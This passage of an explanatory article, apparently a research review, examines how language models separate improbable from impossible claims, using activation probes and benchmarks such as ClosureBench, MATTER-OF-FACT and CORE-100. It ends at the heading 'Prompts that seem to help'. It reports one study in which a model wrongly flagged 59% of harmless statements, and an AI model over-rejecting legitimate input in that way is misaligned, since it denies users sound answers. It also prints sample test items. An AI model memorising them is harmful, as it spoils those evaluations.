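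$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(\text{improbable}_i) - h(\text{impossible}_i)\right]$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations, called a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair, the researchers took the dot product of each sentence's vector with this direction. The sentence with the larger dot product counts as the improbable one.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first pair gives (2, 1) and (0, 2), a difference of (2, −1), and the second gives (3, 0) and (1, −1), a difference of (2, 1). The average difference is (2, 0). If the sentences in a new pair have vectors (1, 4) and (−1, 5), multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the average and adding the results gives 2 and −2, so the first sentence is classified as improbable. The second entry has no influence because it did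 not differ consistently between the categories.

Lepori and colleagues found a separate direction for each pair of categories and tested these directions on three other sets of sentences, using 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified pairs at least as well as sentence probability did for every combination of categories. Results for smaller models were mixed. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a news release about the study, reports roughly 85% accuracy in distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones.

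The directions also distinguished impossible from unlikely sentences in the set that Michaelov and colleagues had used, including those where the impossible word was the related one. Sentence probability again ranked them in the wrong order. So the larger models contained information about the difference that sentence probability did not reflect.

A brake that issues parking tickets is "impossible" for Michaelov and colleagues but "inconceivable" for Lepori and colleagues, who reserve "impossible" for violations of natural law. Success on those sentences therefore reflects a different and easier distinction than recognizing violations of natural law. Only one of the three test sets contained events that were impossible in this stricter sense, such as someone being born with wings. In addition, some directions computed from unlabeled Wikipedia text did about as well on the related-word pairs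 once the researchers had picked the best one, so a broad feature of the activations with no special connection to possibility may separate those sentences.

The distinctions appeared in the same order with larger models, more training and later layers: first nonsense from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. A scientific test depends mostly on the last distinction.

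### Comparing the signal with human judgement

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how people would divide over a sentence. They reduced each sentence to three numbers, one for each of three directions, and fitted a statistical model to people's answers. They then predicted the answers for each sentence from a fit that left that sentence out. For comparison, they did the same with sentence probability alone. These are some results for Gemma 2 9B:

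| Someone is about to … | People answering "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions carry much more information about people's answers than sentence probability, which barely distinguishes the road sentence from the cloud sentence. The percentages come from a formula that the researchers fitted to human answers, with the model's activations as input, so they are not the model's own answers.

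Agreement with people is also an awkward goal for a scientific test, because a signal that reproduces human intuition will reproduce its mistakes. People often misplaced the impossible phrases in Hu, Sosa and Ullman's sorting experiment, and most would probably see nothing odd about a claim that beetroot contains anthocyanins.

Testers also cannot assume that the improbable–impossible direction isolates impossibility. Positions along it correlated with how likely people thought an event was, how easily they could picture it, whether the sentence made sense and even whether it was grammatical. The probable–improbable direction mainly followed people's likelihood ratings. Models may still represent some of these properties separately. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to detect grammatical errors in plausible sentences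 lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on implausible ones.

### A readable signal need not drive the answer

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. As a first check, Lepori and colleagues added their directions to the activations of two models as the models completed 30 sentence openings. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 2B normally continued with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the impossible direction added, its continuations included "new song" and "video game". The directions can therefore influence what a model writes, but not reliably. For example, the impossible direction also produced "laser" as a way to measure furniture, which is possible. The comparison was with unmodified models, so some of the odd continuations could come from any disturbance to the activations, rather than from these directions in particular.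 The experiment also doesn't show whether a model relies on these directions when asked if an event is possible.

Other studies have found large gaps between what models' internal signals distinguish and how the models answer. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied mathematics and programming questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In 11 models trained to follow instructions, a single direction in the model's internal activations separated these questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939 before the model began its answer. Yet the models often answered anyway, for example by giving the cotangent as 0.

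In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models 80 yes-or-no questions whose prompts supplied evidence against common sense, as in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect which answer the evidence supported. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for each model, while the models' own answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time.

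They then intervened in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For 30 ordinary causal questions, they compared the model's next-word probabilities with those for the same question with cause and effect swapped. Removing the direction that encoded the answer eliminated 96% of the difference, so the model makes some use of that direction. But strengthening it alone changed accuracy on the fictional questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing a whole late-layer vector with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. However, a vector from so late in the network may already contain the other question's answer, so this is weak evidence about where the original process went wrong.

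Models can also reject sentences that describe something possible. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements built from contradictions, paradoxes and similar puzzles, along with harmless counterparts such as "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model flagged 93% of the problematic statements but also 59% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. A probe of its activations reached 0.79, so the activations could have supported better answers. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only 17 harmless statements, all written as controls, but the pattern is still over-rejection.

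A probe can help a tester diagnose a wrong answer. If it finds no signal, the model may lack the relevant knowledge. A strong signal suggests the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. However, a probe cannot show where the signal came from. In the beetroot example, the recall model and the pathway model could both contain a readable "impossible" signal, based on a remembered fact in the first and a missing enzyme in the second.

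### From everyday events to scientific claims

Anyone who knows what a brake is can see the problem in the parking-ticket sentence. "The red of this root comes from anthocyanins" has no such obvious problem, and whether it is possible depends on facts about the plant that the sentence leaves out. Comparing it with the same sentence about betalains would not help much. If the root is a beet, a model can favour "betalains" because it has often read that word with "beet", and if it favours "anthocyanins", that may be because the word is more common. Testers can balance such cues, or vary a cue's strength and track the log-probabilities, but the result still describes which sentence the model is more likely to produce.

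The probability a model gives a sentence can differ even more from its verdict on that sentence when the model reasons before answering. Michaelov and colleagues chose base models because they wanted to study knowledge used in prediction rather than the ability to answer questions. A sentence's probability comes from reading it once, with no chance to work anything out. A model that reasons first could give the "brake" sentence the higher probability and still explain correctly that brakes don't issue tickets. The 2025 scores therefore don't measure what such models can do, and a test of them has to ask for a verdict.

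In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how plausible events were. They used sets of four sentences that differed only in who performs an action. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. The models had to rate each event as clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible or clearly implausible. More reasoning generally brought their ratings closer to human judgements, but even the best model was right on only 57% of the somewhat implausible events, such as the hockey player's catch.

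People disagreed most about events near the boundary between impossible and unlikely, so the 57% reflects unclear categories as well as mistakes by the model. For example, nothing prevents a hockey player from catching a soccer ball. The answer is clearer when a claim breaks a written constraint.

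## Writing impossible claims that a shortcut cannot catch

The error in "Beetroot owes its red to anthocyanins" is the claim's most prominent word, "anthocyanins", so a model can reject the claim just by checking that word against what it has learned about beetroot. To test whether a model also checks the rest of a claim, a tester needs impossible claims whose most prominent part is true. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing test sets lack such claims and describes a way to write them.

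### Why most false claims are easy to reject

Test-makers usually produce a false claim by changing one detail of a true one. Liu and colleagues looked at three collections of claims: NLI4CT (about breast cancer trials), SciTab (about tables in computer science papers) and SciVer (about charts). The false claims typically have a changed number, a reversed trend or a swapped name. For example, "The drug helped 40% of patients" might become "The drug helped 60% of patients". The changed detail is the easiest thing to look up, and a model that finds it wrong can reject the claim without reading the rest.

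A model can sometimes classify claims correctly without seeing the evidence. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports an experiment with SciFact, a set of biomedical claims whose false versions people wrote by hand. A classifier that saw only the claims scored well above chance, probably because the false versions contained telltale wording. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, describe a similar finding for FEVER, a large set of claims checked against Wikipedia. Testers can check their own claims the same way, by removing the evidence and seeing whether scores stay above chance. The check works best on claims about invented or little-known systems, because a model may already know whether other claims are true.

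Qiu and colleagues also trained a small model to recognize insufficient evidence, using examples in which a placeholder replaced the evidence. The model scored perfectly on new examples of this kind because it had learned to recognize the placeholder. It failed on all 54 examples with relevant but insufficient evidence, mostly by judging that the evidence supported the claim.

### Three rules for accepting a claim

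A claim usually asserts several things, which Liu and colleagues call its constraints. (These are parts of the claim, unlike the mechanistic constraint that an impossible claim breaks.) Suppose a claim *c* asserts constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, *E* is the set of available evidence, and ⊨ means "establishes". A model could follow any of three rules.

Under the closed-world rule, it accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every constraint:

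$$\text{accept} \iff \text{for every } c_i \text{ there is some } S_i \subseteq E \text{ with } S_i \models c_i$$

Under the open-world rule, it accepts the claim unless the evidence contradicts it:

$$\text{reject} \iff \text{there is some } S \subseteq E \text{ with } S \models \neg c$$

Under salient-constraint checking, it looks only at the salient constraint *c*\*, the one that a single piece of evidence addresses most directly:

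$$\text{accept} \iff \text{there is a single } e \in E \text{ with } e \models c^{*}$$

In the claim "Women with a breast tumour larger than 2 cm can join this trial, whatever their nationality", the salient constraint is the tumour size.

| Content of the trial report | Closed-world | Open-world | Salient constraint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours over 2 cm qualify; women of all nationalities can join | Accept | Accept | Accept |
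| Tumours must be over 5 cm; women of all nationalities can join | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Tumours over 2 cm qualify; only Japanese women can join | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Tumours over 2 cm qualify; nothing about nationality | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Nothing about tumour size; women of all nationalities can join | Reject | Accept | Reject |

Ordinary test sets mostly contain cases like the top two rows, where all three rules give the same verdict, so a high score cannot show which rule a model follows. Liu and colleagues wrote claims for the third row, where the evidence supports the salient constraint but contradicts another. They call these claims compositionally infeasible because finding the contradiction should require combining several pieces of evidence.

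If the report in the fourth row lists every entry requirement, the lack of a nationality requirement is good evidence that women of any nationality can join, but if the report is only an excerpt, the question stays open. A prompt should therefore state which information is complete.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) found that models do not always follow a prompt's statement about whether a record is complete. In one scenario, a software service needs approval before release, and the record doesn't mention approval. A model should answer "unknown" if the prompt describes the record as possibly incomplete, but "false" if it describes the record as complete. In a third version of each scenario, the prompt describes the record as complete only for certain kinds of fact.

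DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all 960 questions correctly, but in the 192 scenarios where the answer depends on the rule, it got all three versions right only 77.4% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so 18.2% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 99.3%. A common mistake was to answer "unknown" even though the prompt said the relevant facts were complete. A tester who lists a plant's enzymes should therefore say that the list is complete and check separately that the model takes this into account.

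### Building a claim with a hidden violation

Liu and colleagues start from a true claim and its source, and have GPT-5-mini build a small graph of statements. Their published example uses a breast cancer trial.

1. **Observations.** The model writes down five facts found directly in the source. Here, patients must have invasive breast cancer, a tumour over 2 cm, an excess of the protein HER2 and no earlier treatment, and only Japanese women are eligible.
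2. **Context.** It writes three statements that each combine at least two observations. One of them is that the trial is restricted to Japanese women with invasive breast cancer.
3. **Interpretation.** It writes three conclusions that each combine at least two context statements, such as what the requirements together imply about who can enrol.
4. **Corruption.** It changes one context or interpretation statement and leaves the observations alone. In the example, the trial becomes open to women of any nationality.
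5. **Propagation.** It works out what follows from the change and writes the false claim: women with a tumour over 2 cm can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

The instructions forbid changed numbers, swapped labels, outside knowledge and any claim that a single sentence or table cell could refute. One of the researchers checked every claim and kept 203 of 242 about trials, 200 of 230 about tables and 180 of 213 about charts. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous. The checker had already seen each claim's intended error, so the check doesn't show that a careful reader would find the error unaided.

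Two of the published examples don't fully follow the instructions. One is the trial claim, which a model can refute just by noticing that only Japanese women are eligible. The claim can still show whether a model reads past the prominent part, but it doesn't test whether the model can combine facts.

The other example concerns a table of methods for answering questions about images. The systems in the table can attend to the whole image, to marked boxes or to both. The corrupted statement is that configurations using one method, TVmax, achieve the highest accuracy in all three attention settings. In the table, TVmax beats its rivals in two settings and has no entry for the third. On the most natural reading, the table neither supports nor contradicts the statement, so the right verdict depends on how the model should treat missing evidence.

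The researchers tested some simpler explanations for a difference in scores. Because the new claims tend to be longer, the researchers rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each collection in a longer, more formal style. Models rejected these about as often as the originals. Having another model rephrase the new claims also made no consistent difference, although samples of 50 are too small to exclude a modest effect.

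### How often models accept these claims

Liu and colleagues tested eight commercial models. Each cell below gives the percentage of ordinary false claims that a model rejected, followed by the percentage of claims with a hidden violation that it rejected.

| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
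| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

All 24 rates fell. On trial reports the drops range from 5.4 to 14.2 points. (The paper's running text gives 3.0 to 12.7, which doesn't match its own table.)

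With about 200 claims of each kind, some of these drops could be chance. For GPT-5.4 on trial reports, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.941 \times 0.059}{200} + \frac{0.887 \times 0.113}{203}} \approx 0.028$$

The 95% confidence interval for its 5.4-point drop therefore runs from about 0 to 11 points, so the drop is near the limit of what a test of this size can detect. The drops of two and three points on tables could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's average drop over the three collections is 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so a small real effect is likely. Gemini 3.0 Flash's 26.7-point drop on charts is about six standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

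Larger Qwen3 models did better on the new claims but still rejected them less often than ordinary false claims. On trial reports, the 32-billion-parameter version rejected 93.6% of ordinary false claims and 73.4% of claims with a hidden violation. The gap can also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On tables, the smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5% of the ordinary claims and 27% of the new ones at temperature 0, but showed no gap at temperature 1.

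Liu and colleagues' conclusion that salient-constraint checking is the models' default procedure seems too strong. A model that checked only the salient constraint would accept every claim with a hidden violation, but the lowest rejection rate in the table is 50.7%. Suppose a model takes the shortcut on a share *f* of these claims and rejects the rest as often as it rejects ordinary false claims. For GPT-5.4 on trial reports, *f* would be 1 − 88.7/94.1, or about 6%. For Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, it would be about 31%.

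Even these shares are accurate only if the shortcut explains the whole drop. The new claims are probably harder, so a model that tried to check every constraint would also make more mistakes on them.

The models always had the relevant document, so the experiment tests whether they check a claim properly rather than whether they can recall the facts. Without any supporting text, a model asked about beetroot could fail because it did not know the facts or because it did not check the claim properly.

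### Finding the facts or combining them

To separate these difficulties, Liu and colleagues added parts of the correct graph to the prompt. When they added the five observations, accuracy on the new claims stayed level for trial reports, rose slightly for tables and fell for charts. Adding the context statements raised accuracy in all three collections. When they also added the interpretations, accuracy reached nearly 100% on trial reports and tables but only returned to its starting level on charts.

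The researchers infer that models can find the facts but struggle to combine them. The result for the observations does suggest that finding facts is not the main problem, but the later gains are harder to interpret. If the false claim came from corrupting a context statement, adding the correct version of that statement gives the model a sentence that directly contradicts the claim, which turns a hard claim into an ordinary one.

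Another language model read the models' written reasoning about trial reports and scored each piece from 0 to 100 on how fully it checked the claim. On claims with a hidden violation, Gemini 3.0 Flash's reasoning averaged 91.4 when the model rejected the claim and 65.1 when it accepted it. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed similar differences.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the verdict partly determines the score. The scoring guide gives the lowest marks to reasoning that accepts a claim because it is locally consistent, or that notes gaps and accepts the claim anyway. The scores also agreed only moderately with a human scorer's on 50 examples, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for correct verdicts and 0.53 for incorrect ones.

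Another experiment distinguished verdicts from reasons more clearly and found that most of a model's correct rejections came with the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, checked its own answers to 198 difficult science questions. It rejected 75 of its wrong answers but identified the actual error in only 19. When told to follow the closed-world rule, it rejected 88 and identified the error in 24.

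### Stricter prompts and extra training

If models merely follow the wrong rule, telling them the right one should help. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash four alternative prompts. Each used either the open-world or the closed-world rule, with or without an instruction to split the claim into parts first. The stricter prompts made the model reject more claims with hidden violations, but also more true claims. The results lay along a single ROC curve. Even with the strictest prompt, the model was worse at rejecting the new claims than the ordinary false ones.

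Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt fell on the same curve. The researchers take this to mean that the two models differ in how readily they accept claims rather than in how well they reason. The main results fit this explanation, since Gemini and Claude have similar balanced accuracy on true claims and claims with a hidden violation, at 80.0% and 81.0% on trial reports, 80.5% and 82.3% on tables, and 68.1% and 67.9% on charts. Claude's smaller drops thus came with more rejections of true claims.

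The explanation does not apply to every model. On trial reports, GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer true claims than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (71.3% against 75.7%) and more claims with a hidden violation (26.6% against 13.8%). Changing the cut-off would move both rates in the same direction, so it cannot account for this difference, and GPT-4o-mini was worse at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

Training had the same trade-off as prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples with hidden violations, both by having it imitate worked answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. They report, without giving figures, that the model became more likely to reject claims in general but no better at combining evidence.

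### Claims that are infeasible but not impossible

Liu and colleagues call a claim infeasible if the supplied evidence rules it out, a much weaker condition than impossibility. For example, the trial could have admitted women of every nationality. Whether the claims are truly impossible is also a question for a larger collection, in which models judge claims without a source document.

*MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) contains 8,400 claims about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model read each of 500 papers and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one "false or clearly infeasible". It was told to use neutral wording and to avoid claims that merely lacked evidence. Every claim carries the date of its source paper, and a system under test may consult only earlier work, so it must predict the result from what scientists knew beforehand.

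Half the claims are true, so guessing gives 50%. The systems tested scored between 58% and 72%. The highest score came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 after it was shown 20 worked examples. Searching earlier papers or running short simulations helped little or not at all.

The labels seem sound. Given the source paper, o4-mini agreed with 96% of them, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 agreed with every label in a smaller sample. A materials scientist who checked 100 claims agreed with 93 labels at first and 99 after seeing the explanations. Models were almost equally accurate on papers published before and after their training data ended, so memorized papers probably contributed little to their accuracy.

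Systems with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in how readily they accept claims. GPT-4o-mini accepted 89% of true claims and rejected 40% of false ones. With 20 worked examples, it accepted 58% of true claims and rejected 75% of false ones, but its overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 66%.

Even a mediocre judge can help researchers choose experiments. With access to earlier papers, o4-mini accepted 60% of true claims and rejected 82% of false ones. Suppose a system generates 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At these rates, o4-mini would keep 60 true hypotheses and 1,782 false ones, so researchers would find 60% of the true hypotheses by testing about a fifth of the total.

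Hardly any of this requires the false claims to be impossible, and the published examples are not impossible. One example from Jansen and colleagues is the claim that the share of retained austenite (a form of iron that can persist after cooling) in a certain steel "cannot be reduced below 15%" by any heat treatment. The claim is false because researchers have done what it rules out, bringing the share below 5% in experiments. Its "cannot" is also just the kind of wording the instructions were meant to exclude.

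Another claim is that a tiny laser-driven spacecraft should keep its sail attached throughout the mission to make course corrections. The laser accelerates the craft for only tens of seconds, so the sail would be useless for steering after that, but engineers could still leave it on.

The clearest example of a claim that is false but not impossible is that adding germanium to the superconductor LaRu₃Si₂ raises its transition temperature from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. The source paper found no such increase. Nobody could fill in the "mechanism" field of a constraint template for this claim without doing the experiment or finding a theory that predicts its result. A model's wrong verdict on the claim therefore reveals little about whether the model applies mechanistic constraints. To test this with the collection, a tester would need to select the claims that break a constraint known before the cut-off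 date.

### When more evidence makes the verdict worse

Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, gave models claims from Matter-of-Fact together with descriptions of the experiments in the source paper, their outcomes, or both. A language model had extracted up to ten experiments and five outcomes from each paper. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on 615 claims, averaged over five runs:

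| Model | Claim alone | With half the experiments | With all experiments | With all outcomes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 52 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 48 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 53 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 55 | 57 | 66 | 66 |

Every model except GPT-5.1 gave worse verdicts when shown what the researchers did but not what they found. Showing half the experiments worsened the verdicts more than showing all of them, though that difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

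Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models are influenced by the overlap in topic between claim and experiment, fail to check whether the experiment tests the claim, and draw overly firm conclusions from partial information. They did not test these explanations separately, but the results on their second dataset offer a clue. The cited literature supports every statement in that dataset, so the right answer is always "feasible". Experiment descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy there from 79% to 98% and brought both Gemini models and Grok above 90%, while GPT-5.1 stayed at 84%.

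The four models that became less accurate on the mixed claims are the same four that became more accurate when every claim was feasible. The simplest explanation is that reading about a relevant experiment made them more likely to accept any claim. This resembles salient-constraint checking, with a well-matched experiment in place of a supported constraint.

With all the extracted outcomes in the prompt, the five models scored between 64% and 66%, while Jansen and colleagues found that stronger models given the whole paper were almost always right. The similar scores from such different models suggest that the extracted outcomes often left out the decisive result. Mohammadi and colleagues checked a sample of the extractions by hand and present mostly favourable examples, but these do not show how often a decisive result was missing. Anyone who condenses evidence for a test should first confirm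 that a person can reach the right verdict from the condensed version.

### A pigment claim that needs two facts

The instructions Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, together with the problems above, suggest some rules for writing impossible claims:

- Start from a written mechanistic constraint, so that the claim is impossible and not just unsupported.
- Keep the most prominent part of the claim true.
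- Make the violation depend on two facts, neither of which rules out the claim by itself.
- Avoid wording that appears only in the impossible claims, such as "cannot" or "regardless".
- Say which information in the prompt is complete.
- Ask someone who does not know the intended error to judge the claim from the same evidence.

A first attempt at an impossible claim about pigments might be "Spinach has working DFR and ANS enzymes, so switching both on in its leaves would turn them red with anthocyanins". The premise is true, as Pucker and colleagues note, but the conclusion fails because spinach, like other betalain plants, appears to lack arGST, the enzyme for the next step.

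This version still leaves a shortcut open. A model that remembers that plants of spinach's family make betalains and no anthocyanins can reject the claim without thinking about enzymes at all. It is safer to describe an unnamed plant and give arGST an invented name, such as enzyme K. The prompt could then contain three facts:

1. The plant's petals contain working versions of all the anthocyanin enzymes up to and including ANS.
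2. A plant can turn the product of ANS into enough anthocyanin to colour a petal only if it has enzyme K.
3. This plant has neither enzyme K nor a substitute for it.

The claim is "DFR and ANS are both at work in this plant's petals, which owe their red colour to anthocyanins". Fact 1 supports the prominent part. Facts 2 and 3 make the claim impossible only in combination, because fact 2 doesn't establish whether the plant has enzyme K and fact 3 doesn't establish what enzyme K does. To confirm that a model uses both, the tester can leave one out and tell the model to judge only from the facts given, allowing "cannot tell" as an answer.

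| Facts in the prompt | Model that checks only the prominent part | Model that combines the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1 and 2 | Accepts | Cannot tell |
| 1 and 3 | Accepts | Cannot tell |

A model that rejects every claim about a plant with a missing enzyme would get the top row right, but it would wrongly reject the claim in the bottom row, which would reveal the shortcut.

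## Pairing impossible claims with possible ones, and scoring the pairs

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car behind (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Eleven chose driving on the first try, but only five did so in all ten runs of a repeat test. Of 10,000 people offered the same two options, 71.5% chose driving.

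"Drive" is the right answer, but a model can reach it for a bad reason. Two of the eleven models, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, argued that producing the food to fuel a walk pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the repeat test Sonar made the same argument every time and concluded "walk". A model could also answer "drive" because it favours driving in general or because it has read about the question. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models chose the car, and Sonar Pro cited the viral test in support.

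Any test made up only of impossible claims has the same ambiguity. Pairing each impossible claim with a possible one resolves it. The most careful work on such pairs so far developed from the car-wash question.

### What the constraint does to the answer

Li and colleagues first studied seven open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. They compared the two possible answers with a score:

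$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. The distance ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and a trip to buy coffee, which doesn't require a car. If the constraint alone determined the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and would hardly change. If the constraint were only one of several considerations, the car-wash curve would look like the coffee curve, shifted towards driving.

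| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee | Score at 10 m, car wash | Starts to favour driving, coffee | Starts to favour driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

All seven models showed the second pattern, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to a car wash 100 metres away. The constraint shifted its score by an average of 2.5, not much more than the 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, which got the question wrong. The larger model was right mostly because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

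I would not conclude from the curves alone that these models fail to use the constraint. A longer distance is an extra reason to drive even when the car is needed at the destination, so the score of a model that uses the constraint could fall too. The coffee prompts also don't mention a car, and the word "car" may account for part of the shift. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

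### From 500 prompts to 100 matched pairs

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Most of its 500 prompts contain a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, that conflicts with an unstated requirement. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the 142 basic scenarios where the requirement applies. Their average was lowest, at 61.5%, when an object had to be present at the destination, as in the car wash example. Averages for the other types of requirement ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

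HOB also has 141 rewrites that remove the requirement. Average accuracy on these was only 73.9%, which suggests that some models act on such requirements by default. But the rewrites differ from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes in wording could also explain the low accuracy.

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which one small edit removes the constraint. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the item light enough to carry. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five trained raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. The final 100 came from 141 candidates.

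Each scenario also has a version that states the requirement, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry, and one that adds an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the colour of the couch's cover. Llama 4 Scout chose the right action 16 percentage points more often with the stated requirement than with the irrelevant detail. The strongest models improved by almost nothing because they rarely missed the requirement.

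### Selectivity and one-sided accuracy

Let *p*ₐ be the share of trials in which a model acts on the constraint when it applies, and *p*ᵣ the share in which it does so after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity and balanced accuracy are then

$$S = p_A - p_R, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A + 1 - p_R) = \frac{1+S}{2}$$

A one-sided test measures only *p*ₐ. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives

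$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_R - (1-p_A)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the rate at which the model applies a constraint that isn't there, and the second is the rate at which it misses a real one. A one-sided test therefore overrates any model that makes the first error more often than the second. For GPT-5.4 the rates are 0.306 and 0.084, so its one-sided score of 0.916 is 0.111 higher than its balanced accuracy.

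Li and colleagues gave each prompt to ten models seven times. The models chose between two labelled options, and a program read their choices.

| | Acts on constraint when present (*p*ₐ) | Acts on constraint when absent (*p*ᵣ) | *S* | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
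| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

One-sided accuracy was too high for all ten models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and each gap remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from first to fourth, GPT-5.4 falling from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rising from fifth to second. The exact order near the top is uncertain because the 95% intervals for selectivity overlap, running from 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The human figure is probably too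 high, because the same ratings determined which scenarios entered the set.

The car-wash failure also appeared in other scenarios where an object had to be present. In scenarios of this type, the models acted on the constraint in 73% of trials, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

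The results date from July 2026. Real Python, a programming site, lists GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon as October and November releases. None of them appears to have a published CORE-100 score, so the table may not describe the best current models.

### Prompts that seem to help

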